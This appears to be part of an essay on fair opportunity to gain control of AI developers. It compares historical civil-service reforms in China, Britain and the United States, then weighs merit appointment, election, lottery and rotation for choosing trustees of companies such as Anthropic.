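Ngozi in Lagos and Claire in San Francisco are two hypothetical girls with equal ability and ambition. To reach a position of control through the usual technical career, each has to pass four stages. The percentages below are invented, and each applies to someone who has passed the earlier stages.

| Stage | Claire | Ngozi |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a first-rate technical education | 20% | 4% |
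| Gets permission to work in the United States | 100% | 25% |
| Gets a senior job at a developer | 5% | 5% |
| Gets a position of control | 2% | 2% |
| Overall chance | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Claire's chance is 20 times Ngozi's, although the developer treats them identically. If the developer opened its board to fair competition and doubled both their chances at the last stage, the ratio would stay at 20. If the United States guaranteed Ngozi a visa, the ratio would fall to 5. The remaining gap comes from schooling, and closing it would require the transfers between countries that Rawls and Miller reject.

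Caney and Moellendorf would say that Ngozi has the same complaint as an equally able girl from a poor family in San Francisco. Rawls would direct most of her complaint at Nigeria's own institutions, which other countries may have a duty to help improve. On Nagel's view, the United States owes her respect for her human rights but not an equal chance. Butt would probably count a twentyfold gap as an obvious inequality that international institutions should oppose, without deciding what an exactly equal chance would be.

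Class also matters within Lagos. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an investor who joined OpenAI's board in 2025, was born in Nigeria and went to school in Lagos before studying at Oxford and Harvard. His father was a professor of medicine. Someone with that background may have a better chance of controlling an AI developer than a poor child in San Francisco. A poor child in Lagos is disadvantaged by both class and nationality.

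The table also leaves out people who never work in technology. Suppose Ngozi becomes a respected judge in Lagos. She might make an excellent trustee of Anthropic, and she could attend most meetings by video without moving to the United States. The current trustees choose new ones, so they could invite applications from abroad without any government changing its visa rules. They might have to exclude her from some discussions if Anthropic's work involved classified information, but most of a trustee's job is choosing directors.

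## How state offices were opened to talent

Anthropic's trustees could decide at any time to let anyone apply to join them. Governments have much more experience of opening posts that a small circle used to fill, and historians and economists have measured the results in China, Britain and the United States. No one appears to have compared those reforms with AI developers, so the comparisons below are extrapolations.

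### The imperial examinations

China began to choose officials by written examination in 605, on a small scale at first. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, from 1368 until 1905, examinations were the main route into the governing elite.

Bai and Jia (2015) describe the Qing examination system in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*. A candidate first sat an examination in the capital of his prefecture, an area of ten to twenty counties. If he passed, he was exempt from taxes and corporal punishment but had no government post. He could then compete in his province for a degree that qualified him for minor offices. Provincial winners went on to a national examination in Beijing, and those who passed became *jinshi*, or "presented scholars". Over 90% of the 4,200 most senior Qing officials held the *jinshi* degree.

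Few candidates passed China's civil service examinations. Elman (2014) estimates in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* that about 1.5 million men sat the local examinations under the Ming. Some 75,000 of them reached the provincial stage and 6,000 the national one. The Qing held 112 national examinations, which produced about 27,000 *jinshi*, or roughly 240 each time.

Officials worked to make the examinations fair. Clerks copied out every essay so that examiners could not recognise a candidate's handwriting, and the sons of central government officials had to compete in their fathers' home prefectures. In 1781 the emperor had 56 officials in Gansu province executed for selling degrees. But Elman writes that examiners eventually had too many essays to read each one carefully, so the final rankings were haphazard.

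The examinations did not meet even formal equality of opportunity, because the state barred women, Buddhist and Daoist clergy, local government clerks, and people in occupations that the law classed as "mean". Merchants' sons gained the right to compete only under the Ming.

Regional quotas dealt with another kind of inequality. Southern China was richer, and its candidates did better in the examinations. In 1425 the government reserved 40% of the highest degrees for the north, and a year later it changed the split to 55% for the south, 35% for the north and 10% for a new central region. Each prefecture also had a fixed number of places at the lowest level. Such quotas don't improve poor schools, but they stop a region with poor schools from losing every place. An AI developer could do something similar by reserving some trustee seats for people from countries without a frontier developer.

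### Patronage and purchase in Britain

In early nineteenth-century Britain, ministers and their political allies nominated people for government jobs. In an 1854 report, two senior officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, attacked the practice and complained that the civil service attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable". They proposed that an independent board choose recruits by competitive examination and that later promotion depend on merit.

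Ministers were slow to open the civil service to competition. From 1855 a Civil Service Commission tested departments' nominees, which kept out the worst candidates but did not let anyone else apply. William Gladstone's government introduced open competition for most departments in 1870. The Foreign Office stayed outside the scheme for decades.

Parliament had already imposed open competition on a private company. The East India Company ruled much of India, and its directors gave posts in its civil service to the sons of relatives and friends. An act of 1853 ended that privilege and opened the posts to competitive examination. The government held the examination only in London until 1922, so few Indians could compete for the posts.

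Army commissions were a different problem because officers had paid for them. A man who joined an ordinary infantry regiment as an ensign, the lowest officer rank, paid an official price of £450. At each promotion up to lieutenant-colonel, officially priced at £4,500, he paid the difference in price and often an illegal premium. When he retired, he sold the rank to his successor and lived on the proceeds. The artillery and the engineers always trained and promoted their officers without this system.

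Edward Cardwell, Gladstone's war minister, introduced a bill in 1871 to end the purchase of officers' commissions and compensate the officers, including for the illegal premiums they had paid, at an expected cost of about £8 million. When the House of Lords held up the bill, the government had Queen Victoria cancel the royal warrant that permitted purchase. Officers then stood to lose their money unless the bill passed, so the Lords passed it. Rich families kept much of their advantage because officers in many regiments still could not live on their pay.

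### The Pendleton Act

American presidents and their parties used to hand out federal jobs to supporters, who often had to give part of their wages to the party. In *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?*, Moreira and Pérez (2022) explain how the Pendleton Act of 1883 changed this for some jobs. In the Washington departments, the act mainly covered clerks and technical staff who earned between $900 and $1,800 a year, about 60% of all positions. It left out labourers at the bottom and, at the top, bureau chiefs and officials who needed Senate approval.

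Most applicants took tests in spelling, copying, handwriting and arithmetic, and examiners marked the papers anonymously. For each vacancy, the Civil Service Commission sent the hiring official the names of the top four scorers, and the official had to choose one of them. The law also divided the Washington jobs among the states by population. Officials could still specify whether they wanted a man or a woman, and about 85% of those hired through the examinations were men.

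### Whether examinations displaced connections

The earliest evidence comes from China's Tang dynasty (618–907). *Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose* (Wen et al., 2024) traces the careers of 3,640 men from their tomb epitaphs. Over the period, aristocratic pedigree came to matter less for a man's career, and passing the examination came to matter more. Among men who passed, a father's status made no difference to the rank they reached, according to the press release *China's medieval Tang dynasty had a surprising level of social mobility* (2024). But all of these men belonged to the elite, so the epitaphs provide little evidence about the prospects of a farmer's son.

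The strongest study of connections, *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2017), traces 456 governors in 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Examinations spread through the home civil service after 1870, but the Colonial Secretary personally chose governors until a 1930 reform put the appointments under an independent board. The study counts a governor as connected to the Colonial Secretary if they shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university.

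Governors served for six years, but Colonial Secretaries lasted only about three on average, so a governor could begin a term under a stranger and finish it under an old schoolfellow, in the same job and colony. This let Xu compare the same governor with and without a connection to the Colonial Secretary. Before 1930, a governor earned about 10% more when he was connected, because he got better-paid colonies, and he raised about 4% less revenue in a given post. Xu's *The costs of public sector patronage*, in Microeconomic Insights, traces most of the lost revenue to tax exemptions for the settler elite. The pay and revenue gaps both disappeared after 1930.

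Xu points out that patronage could have improved performance, since a minister may know things about a friend that an examiner can't discover, and a loyal friend may need less supervision. Anthropic's founders could defend co-optation on similar grounds. The colonial record is evidence against that defence, but it covers only one organisation and one easily measured result, tax revenue. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well a trustee protects the public from a dangerous model.

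In Washington, people hired through examinations were less likely to be the sons of officials or to come from counties that had voted for the party in power. Outside Washington, Moreira and Pérez (2021) found in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* that customs offices got around the rules by shifting their hiring towards jobs the act did not cover. The share of customs workers who earned less than $900 nearly doubled. The customs service gained better-qualified staff who stayed longer, but it did not collect revenue any more cheaply.

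### Who could afford to compete

Ho Ping-ti's *Aspects of Social Mobility in China, 1368–1911* (1959) made the classic case that China's examinations let ordinary families rise. Ho, a historian, wrote that late imperial China probably had more social mobility than is usual even in modern Western societies. He used lists of *jinshi*, holders of the highest degree, that recorded their ancestors. Under the Ming, 47.5% came from families in which nobody had held even the lowest degree for three generations. Under the Qing, the figure fell to 19.1%. A later count used 57 Ming lists, compared with Ho's 22, and put the Ming share at 56%.

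Critics accept that the examinations let in newcomers but doubt that they were poor. Ho's figures count a landowner's son as a newcomer if his father and grandfather had never passed an examination. Elman argues that the system moved people within the upper part of society, and that peasants, artisans and traders, about 90% of the population, were not among the highest graduates. The examinations required years of study in classical Chinese, which differed greatly from everyday speech, and government schools admitted only boys who could already read it.

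Ho also looked only at a man's direct ancestors, though a rich uncle could pay for a tutor as well as a father could. Cameron Campbell, Qin Xue and Shengbin Wei therefore counted wider kin for 34,313 nineteenth-century degree holders. Frog in Well's *Passing the Exams* (2025) reports that 28.4% of the *jinshi* listed no relative with a degree, while 32.9% listed ten or more. The 28.4% is higher than Ho's figure for the Qing, although a wider search should find more relatives with degrees and so fewer newcomers. The two figures are hard to compare because the lists differ and the men reported their relatives themselves.

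Bai and Jia cite a calculation that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to support one candidate for the lowest examination, and that 30% to 40% of households owned that much. So most families had little chance without a patron, although the law let most of their sons compete. Clans sometimes paid for a promising boy from a poorer branch.

The British examinations probably favoured the wealthy more openly than the American ones. Moreira and Pérez cite the political scientist Merilee Grindle's argument that the designers chose material that only men with an Oxford or Cambridge education could master. The American examiners claimed that an ordinary public school education was enough, and 55% of applicants with no more than that passed.

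The American examinations still hurt people from poor families. Moreira and Pérez matched federal staff lists from 1871 to 1893 with census records of the employees' childhood homes. They compared how employees' family backgrounds changed in jobs that became subject to examination and in jobs that did not. They could trace full family details for only about 12% of employees, but the results held up when they adjusted for this.

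| Background of new employees | Effect of the examinations |
|---|---|
| Parents' wealth | About 6 percentile ranks higher |
| Father in a profession | Up 5 percentage points, from 11% |
| Father in unskilled work | Down 2.4 points |
| Born abroad | Down 4 points |
| Both parents born abroad | Down 7 points |
| Black | No change |

The upper middle class gained the most. Families between the 60th and 80th percentiles of wealth supplied about 15% of new staff in the affected jobs before the act and about 25% after it. The poorest fifth lost the most, and the richest fifth kept its large share.

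Moreira and Pérez attribute this to differences in who had schooling and who had connections. City party organisations courted poor and immigrant voters and rewarded some of them with jobs. If the poor make up 30% of the applicants with a party's backing but only 15% of those with a good education, a government that switches from rewarding backing to rewarding education will halve their share of the jobs. The examinations did hurt poorer applicants most in states where access to schooling was most unequal. Moreira and Pérez add that this does not make patronage the better system.

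The act replaced favours with anonymous tests, which moved these jobs closer to formal equality of opportunity. The result suggests that it may also have moved them further from Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, so open competition may not always be a step towards that principle. The data can't settle this, because nobody measured the applicants' native talent.

### The abolition of 1905

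The Qing court wanted modern schools, and Japan's victory over Russia convinced it that China could not wait. On 2 September 1905 it abolished the civil service examinations at every level, although the country lacked the schools and teachers to replace them. The new system valued foreign study, which ordinary families could rarely afford. Few Chinese families had ever produced an official, but the end of the examinations seems to have angered people who had only hoped their family would.

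Bai and Jia used the old quotas to measure the effect of the abolition. The government had most often allotted 8, 12, 15 or 20 places to each county or prefecture and hardly ever changed these numbers as populations grew, so people's chances of getting a place differed greatly between prefectures. Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906, and compared 262 prefectures before and after the abolition.

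Prefectures with more places per head became more likely than others to produce revolutionaries only after September 1905. From then on, a prefecture with twice as many places per head was about 8 percentage points more likely to produce at least one revolutionary in a given year, when the average was 16%. It was also about 5 points more likely to have an early uprising in the 1911 revolution, when the average was 15%.

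The favoured prefectures were no more likely than others to take part in the Boxer Rebellion, an anti-foreign uprising of 1899 to 1901 that had little to do with the examinations. This suggests that they were not simply more rebellious. Bai and Jia conclude that abolishing the examinations mobilised people who had lost their hope of advancement. Their comparison shows where revolutionaries came from, but it can't show whether the dynasty would have survived if the examinations had continued.

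The candidates had lost only a small chance, since Bai and Jia calculate that a man in an average prefecture who could try ten times had about a 0.27% chance of gaining even the lowest degree. People may therefore value a fair chance far more than its odds suggest, which supports the view that closing positions matters even if hardly anyone would win one. But the Chinese candidates lost a route that had existed for centuries, while outsiders have never had a route to the boards of AI developers. The candidates' loss may be more like what would happen if AI closed law or medicine to new entrants.

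### Why incumbents gave way

People who controlled closed posts usually opened them because someone stronger wanted them opened or because they expected to lose control anyway. In China, the examinations helped emperors weaken the aristocratic clans of the northwest, which had dominated high office. The Manchu emperors of the Qing, who had conquered China, kept the examinations partly to win the cooperation of the Chinese elite.

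In the United States, a disappointed office seeker shot President James Garfield in July 1881, and his murder turned the public against patronage. After the Democrats won the House of Representatives in 1882, the Republicans feared losing the presidency two years later, so they backed the Pendleton Act to protect the officials they had already appointed. The act did not give those officials secure jobs, but a Democratic president could no longer fill their places freely with Democrats.

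Britain came closest to giving up patronage voluntarily, since Gladstone's ministers gave up their own power to nominate officials. But they did so sixteen years after the Northcote-Trevelyan report, and department heads who disliked the change could opt out. Army officers gave way only when they would otherwise have lost the money they had paid for their commissions.

Founders of AI developers might respond to similar pressures. If Anthropic's founders expected their special share to end soon, and feared that an investor would then win the board seats it controls, they might prefer to fill those seats through an open selection process while they could still design it. Governments also have leverage when a developer needs their permission. California's attorney general used this leverage in 2025 to secure the OpenAI Foundation's control over the company, but not to open the Foundation's own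 board seats.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The reforms are a better precedent for a developer's ordinary jobs than for its positions of control. Congress exempted bureau chiefs from the Pendleton examinations, and British ministers went on choosing colonial governors for sixty years after they opened clerkships to competition. Xu notes that the US president still has discretion over appointments to more than 8,000 senior federal posts. States have mostly controlled their top offices through elections, but customers and bystanders do not elect the people who run AI developers.

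Another difference is ownership. A government that opened its clerkships was changing the rules for its own staff, whereas Anthropic's founders hold their votes under a charter that investors accepted. Legislation could still change those voting rights. Army commissions were also property, and Parliament ended the trade in them by paying the owners. The East India Company was a private business, but Parliament took away its directors' right to give out jobs once the company was governing millions of people. However, Parliament opened only the company's civil service, and shareholders went on electing most of the directors.

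Compensation would also be harder to calculate for founders than for officers, because an officer's rank had an official price. Anthropic's founder share pays no dividends, and no one has ever sold it, so a legislature would have to decide what control alone is worth.

A partial reform might fail as the customs reform did. If a law opened the trustees' seats at Anthropic but left the founders' share alone, the company could move decisions towards the founders, much as customs offices moved hiring towards jobs paying less than $900. A reform would have to cover every position that could overrule the open ones.

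The hardest difference to overcome is that nobody agrees on what an examination for these positions would test. Arithmetic and clear handwriting were plainly useful to a clerk in 1883, but people disagree about what makes a developer careful, and a written exam can't show whether someone would resist pressure to release a dangerous model. The syllabus would also be a problem, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a frontier model is confidential. Chinese candidates studied published classics, and American ones studied what the public schools taught, but a demanding technical test for these positions would favour people who had already worked at a developer.

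Britain never used examinations to choose its colonial governors. The reform of 1930 left the choice to human judgement but moved it to an independent board, and after that a governor's ties to the minister no longer affected his promotion. An AI developer could choose its trustees and directors the same way, though it would still have to decide who sits on the board.

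## Choosing overseers by merit, election, lottery or rotation

Four methods could decide who oversees an AI developer, and they tend to favour different people:

- Under merit appointment, a panel compares applicants against stated criteria and picks the best.
- In an election, everyone who has a vote chooses among the candidates.
- In a lottery, also called sortition, chance picks the members from a pool.
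- Rotation limits how long anyone may serve, so that seats pass from person to person. It needs one of the other methods to find the next holder.

A good method of choosing overseers gives people fair opportunity, produces competent overseers and lets somebody hold them to account. It also makes it hard for the company or another interest to capture them, that is, to get them to serve it instead of the public.

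### Appointment on merit

Merit appointment comes closest to formal equality of opportunity, because anyone may apply and the best applicant gets the seat. The main difficulty is deciding what "best" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mediocre ice hockey player whose brawls sell tickets, who may be better qualified than a more skilful player if the club exists to make money. The encyclopedia proposes judging applicants by how well they would advance the legitimate aims of the enterprise. If a trust exists to protect the public, an unknown auditor who asks awkward questions may be better qualified than a famous trustee who reassures investors.

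Choosing overseers by merit works only if someone independent applies the criteria. When Anthropic's board chose the company's first trustees, it looked for "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. These are sensible qualities, but the board both set the criteria and decided who met them, even though the trustees would oversee its own company. Outsiders could check more precise criteria more easily, but requiring long experience with frontier models would exclude nearly everyone, much as a demanding technical test would.

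An independent panel still leaves the problem of who chooses its members, but several bodies can share that choice. If a court, a science academy and a legislature each named a third of the members, a company would have to win over nominees from at least two of these bodies to control the panel.

Appointment by merit provides less accountability, because a timid expert stays in office until someone with the power to remove them does so. It may also favour people whose families could pay for a long education, as the Pendleton Act's civil service examinations did in Washington.

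### Election

Elections give all voters an equal say but do not treat all candidates equally. The political theorist Bernard Manin, in *The principles of representative government* (1997), gives four reasons why elections favour people who already stand out. Voters may choose on any ground they like, including looks. They need some difference between candidates to choose, so a quality that most people share does not help anyone win. They notice conspicuous people more and judge them more strongly. Becoming known also costs money.

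Manin compares elections with examinations. Examiners announce their standards in advance, so candidates can work to meet them, but candidates in an election may learn what voters wanted only from the result. Voters pick people who seem superior by their society's standards. If they think good speakers make good rulers, for example, they will elect good speakers, who may not govern well.

The size of the electorate also matters. In the 1780s, the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the US Constitution, feared that very large districts would make wealth the main route to a seat. An election for an AI developer's overseers would have an enormous district, either a whole country or all the developer's users, so a famous candidate such as a television presenter would probably beat an unknown auditor.

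Manin considers elections democratic in some respects, because the poorest citizen's vote counts as much as the richest citizen's and voters can dismiss the people they chose. Public funding and spending limits could also remove the advantage of money, though not the other three advantages. Proportional systems such as the single transferable vote can guarantee seats to minorities. When five seats are being filled, any group with more than a sixth of the votes can secure one if its members vote together.

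Elections hold overseers accountable better than the other methods do, but their advantage is smaller for this kind of work. Voters can punish an overseer after a disaster but rarely learn about a disaster that an overseer prevented. Companies can also spend money to influence elections. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political network that started with more than $100 million.

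### Lotteries in Athens

The Athenians filled about 600 of their roughly 700 public offices by lot. According to Manin, any citizen aged thirty or over could volunteer, which meant about 20,000 men in the fourth century BC. Women, slaves and resident foreigners were excluded. Before a man took office, examiners asked whether he had paid his taxes, done his military service and treated his parents well, but they did not test his ability. He served for a year and could not hold the same office again. Any citizen could propose a vote of no confidence in him, and he had to account for his conduct when he left. Manin thinks these risks discouraged people who doubted their own ability from volunteering.

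The Athenians also chose by lot the Council of 500, which prepared the Assembly's business, and the 6,000 citizens from whom the courts drew their juries. Juries of 501 or more could overturn the Assembly's decisions. But the Athenians elected their generals and chief financial officials, because they thought competence was vital in those posts. These officials could stand for re-election as often as they liked, and Phocion was a general for forty-five years.

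According to Xenophon, Socrates mocked choosing officials by lottery because nobody chooses a ship's pilot that way. Manin replies that magistrates mostly carried out what the Assembly and the courts had decided, so they were not supposed to be pilots. This reply doesn't help much with AI, because deciding whether to release a dangerous model is more like a general's work than a clerk's. *Lot as a Democratic Device of Selection* (1984), a study of the Athenian system, likewise concludes that election was preferable when a few people had to make important decisions.

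### Whether a lottery ignores merit

A lottery can violate formal equality of opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a panel could tell which applicants would do the job best, giving them all the same chance would not be selection on merit. A lottery satisfies the principle only if the applicants are equally qualified or nobody can tell them apart at a reasonable cost.

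The exception may cover many applicants for oversight posts. A panel can probably identify applicants who don't understand the technology, but it can't reliably rank the rest by how well they would resist pressure from a chief executive. If it draws lots among them, no applicant can fairly complain that it passed over someone better.

A defender of lotteries can argue that merit depends on what the seat is for. If overseers are there to decide what risks the public should bear, a bus driver may be as well qualified as an economist. This argument works for a body that sets limits on what developers may do, but not for one that has to judge whether a particular safety test was adequate.

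### Guerrero's lottocracy

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would entirely replace elected legislatures with ones chosen by lottery. He argues that voters know too little to hold politicians to account, which lets powerful interests capture those in office. In *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's 2024 book of the same name, Greene (2026) describes the plan for twenty legislatures, each with 450 randomly selected members and responsible for one subject, such as health care or trade.

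Guerrero answers the worry about competence by proposing to train members. In an interview for the University of Virginia School of Law, he explains that they would hear from experts, advocates and people with a stake in the subject before developing policies. Members would also owe their seats to nobody, including donors and party leaders. However, they would depend on the people who taught them, and an AI developer would hold much of the information about its own models.

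He puts a citizen's lifetime chance of serving at about 12%, which he thinks is worth more than a vote that will almost never change a result. This figure must depend on many state and local bodies, because only about 1 in 1,400 people would ever serve at the federal level. According to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, another review of the book, 3,000 new members would join the federal legislatures each year, while about 4.2 million Americans reach adulthood.

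Guerrero distinguishes moral from political accountability for a decision, and thinks moral accountability matters more and does not need elections. Greene objects that people value both partly because political accountability supports moral accountability, since a politician who can lose office has a reason to explain decisions properly. Greene also agrees with John Stuart Mill that assemblies benefit from organised opposition, and warns that a mass movement would have no obvious outlet under a lottery, where campaigning cannot change who is chosen.

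This objection is weaker against a lottery for a few posts inside an elected system. If citizens drawn by lot oversaw one AI developer, an angry public could still elect a government that regulated the developer.

### Small bodies and random samples

Larger randomly selected bodies tend to resemble the population more closely. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population. Each seat has an 80% chance of going to someone outside the group, so a body of five has no member of the group 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). With fifty seats this almost never happens. A small body can also over-represent the group by chance.

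| Result for a group with 20% of the population | Five seats | Fifty seats |
|---|---|---|
| No seats | 33% | 1 in 70,000 |
| A majority | 6% | 1 in 2 million |

Organisers of a lottery for five seats can reserve places for only a few characteristics. Two sexes, four regions and three income bands make 24 combinations, and five people can cover at most five of them. So although the lottery gives everyone in the pool a fair chance of a seat, it doesn't make the five people representative.

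### Rotation and the loss of experience

Aristotle described one form of democratic freedom as ruling and being ruled in turn. Manin explains that this might lead to fairer decisions, because officials who recently had to obey orders know what that is like, and those who will soon have to obey them again have a reason to be fair. Rotation also suits a lottery better than an election, because term limits stop voters from re-electing someone they want.

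Rotation greatly increases the number of people who ever serve. If a five-member body replaced all its members with new people each year, 100 people would serve over twenty years, compared with five if no one were replaced.

| Rule | People who serve in twenty years |
|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 5 |
| One-year terms, and members renew 90% of them | 14 or 15 |
| Single five-year terms, with one member replaced each year | 24 |
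| Single one-year terms | 100 |

The lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its one-year terms ensure that trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. But short terms also make it easy for three trustees to drop a colleague who disagrees. Limiting trustees to a single term removes the pressure to agree with colleagues. It also removes the prospect of reappointment as a reward for doing the job well.

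Overlapping five-year terms largely avoid the loss of experience that is the usual objection to term limits. With one term ending each year, four of the five overseers would always have served for at least a year. If all five left every year, the chief executive would always know far more than they did, and they would rely on the company's staff for guidance.

Members who must leave need other jobs. If the law barred them from working for the company they had overseen, as it could bar public inspectors, engineers who expect to return to the industry might not apply.

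### Landemore's plan for AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), proposes to involve the public in three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots, which reach about a billion people, to ask what the technology should and should never do. This could produce a draft constitution for AI within months.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
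3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could amend or replace the draft.

Landemore admits that chatbots might distort what people tell them, since *The Economist* found that models often show more extreme values than the average person in international surveys. This risk is one reason for the later stages. No court could enforce the result, which Landemore compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments often violate the declaration, but their critics can still cite it.

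In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026) give a further reason for a global assembly. They compare developers to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each would prefer a share of the stag to a hare, but will chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Similarly, developers and governments might slow down if they trusted one another to do so. Evaluators whom a company engages cannot provide that trust, but Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments could.

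This seems optimistic about what citizens can verify. Members drawn by lot would have no stake in either side's success, but they could not inspect a data centre themselves, so a suspicious government would still have to trust the inspectors who briefed them. In both articles, Landemore aims to influence the people who hold the positions that control developers, and does not ask for open competition for those positions.

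### What companies and governments have tried

Landemore describes how several companies have asked members of the public about AI. In 2022 Meta, Stanford University and a consultancy held online discussions about bullying in virtual reality, and Meta later held two on generative AI. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public views, but never used them on a scale close to the number of people it reaches. Anthropic worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to train a test model on principles supplied by ordinary Americans. In some respects this model was less biased than the one trained on the company's own principles.

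Local and national governments have preferred smaller assemblies that meet for longer. In Snohomish County, Washington, organisers sent 15,000 letters to find members for an assembly on how the county should use AI. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, 29 residents met for about 40 hours over three weekends. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the number of residents at 40 and reports that the assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

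In French-speaking Switzerland, the federal statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses for an assembly, whose members made 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center). Belgium ran a panel over three weekends while it held the presidency of the European Union in 2024 (IEU Monitoring, 2024). The European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act before the panel finished.

| Exercise | Participants | How organisers chose them | Did it bind anyone? |
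|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Meta and its partners recruited them | No |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each | Meta and its partners recruited them | No |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A sample meant to represent the country | No |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | 10 teams | From nearly 1,000 applicants | No |
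| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 in 159 countries | Claude users who agreed to take part | No |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | Random selection | No |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Random selection | No |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 or 40 | Random selection, balanced by age, sex, background and residence | No, but the council promised to respond |

Non-binding advice can still have some effect. Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from its 2023 exercise to Claude's constitution. But the company chose which principle to adopt, and Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with contributions from the model and some outside experts.

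Random selection also doesn't remove the advantages of class, because most people who are invited decline, and those who work at weekends or have no childcare are less likely to accept. Paying participants helps, and the Athenians paid their councillors and jurors for the same reason.

Some recent proposals would make such bodies permanent or more powerful. *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, from the University of Edinburgh, reports a recommendation that Britain create a standing assembly on AI. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a randomly selected council that would choose a few acceptable constitutions for AI models. The US government would then buy only from developers that adopted one of them. This would pressure companies that want federal contracts, though they could refuse and give up the business.

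### Proposals for public seats on boards

Two American proposals from June 2026 would put public representatives on AI developers' boards. One, a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, would take half the stock of large AI companies through a one-time tax. According to his office, a seven-member commission would vote these shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

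According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, certain commission seats would go to people who represent labour, privacy and public safety, or who have expertise in AI safety or in managing large funds. No more than four commissioners could come from one party. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, adds in *An End to AI Competition* that the commission would name directors to each company's board, who would have to pursue the commission's goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

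The bill would make control of AI more accountable to elected politicians, but it would not open the seats to competition. A person without contacts in Congress would have little chance of getting on the list. The bill would also concentrate power, because four commissioners could decide how to cast a large block of votes in every major American developer. A president who wanted to influence all of those companies would need to win over only one small body.

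Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a simpler rule in *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026). The public would elect, or public authorities would appoint, just over half the directors of every frontier AI company, and these directors could not go back to work for a major technology company afterwards. On a board of seven, a majority is four seats, the number that Anthropic's trustees already fill. His proposal would therefore change who chooses those four directors, but they would still outnumber the other three. It leaves open whether voters or officials would choose the public directors, although that would largely determine who could win a seat.

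### Five trustees and five ways to choose them

Suppose a body of five trustees appoints most of an AI developer's directors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Under co-optation, any three who agree can go on choosing people who agree with them. The trustees could instead accept open applications, hold an election, draw lots among qualified candidates, or use a mixed design such as this one:

1. A panel named by several independent bodies publishes its criteria and accepts applications from anyone in the world.
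2. The panel certifies everyone who meets the criteria, without ranking them.
3. Each year a public lottery picks one new trustee from the certified candidates, for a single term of five years.
4. Each year fifty randomly chosen citizens question the trustees, and can dismiss one by a two-thirds vote.

| Design | Fair opportunity | Competence | Accountability | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
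| Co-optation | Poor | Probably good | Weak, mainly to fellow trustees | Poor once three members agree |
| Open application | Good, if the criteria are fair | Good | Weak without a power of removal | Depends on who names the panel |
| Election | Favours the famous and the rich | Uncertain | Strong | Vulnerable to campaign money |
| Lottery among the qualified | Good, if the pool is broad | Adequate | Weak without a power of removal | Good before the draw, less so afterwards |
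| Mixed design | Good, if the pool is broad | Adequate to good | Moderate | Good |

One objection to the mixed design is that it may reject the best candidate. If one applicant is clearly better than the rest, a lottery among a hundred will probably miss them. The panel could avoid this by setting a higher standard, but the pool would be smaller and probably more privileged. If four in five certified candidates came from wealthy families, the lottery would choose all five trustees from such families 33% of the time.

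A lottery can be fair to everyone in the pool and still exclude most citizens, as one did in Athens. At one stage the Athenians chose their chief magistrates, the archons, by lot from a group of wealthy men whom the citizens had elected. A note in *Lot as a Democratic Device of Selection* suggests that this may have weakened ordinary citizens' control, because they could no longer make sure that a popular candidate won.

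The lottery's main advantage over open application is that it makes capture harder. Suppose a company gets ten friendly candidates onto a list of a hundred every year. Each draw has a 10% chance of producing a friendly trustee, so friendly trustees would hold a majority of the five seats less than 1% of the time. If a panel made the final choice, the company would only need to influence the panel.

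Much of what trustees know is confidential, which would make it harder for the fifty citizens to review their work. The citizens could still ask whether the trustees had requested the information they needed, whether the company had provided it, and what the trustees had done with it. Juries judge doctors and engineers in much the same way. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* includes this kind of after-the-fact review among the tasks that suit citizens' assemblies.

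Anthropic's trustees could introduce part of this design themselves by advertising the next vacancy, publishing their criteria and drawing lots among the applicants who met them. Giving fifty citizens the power to dismiss trustees would require changing the terms of the trust. Under the terms the lawyers described in 2023, the trustees and the stockholders could agree to that change together.
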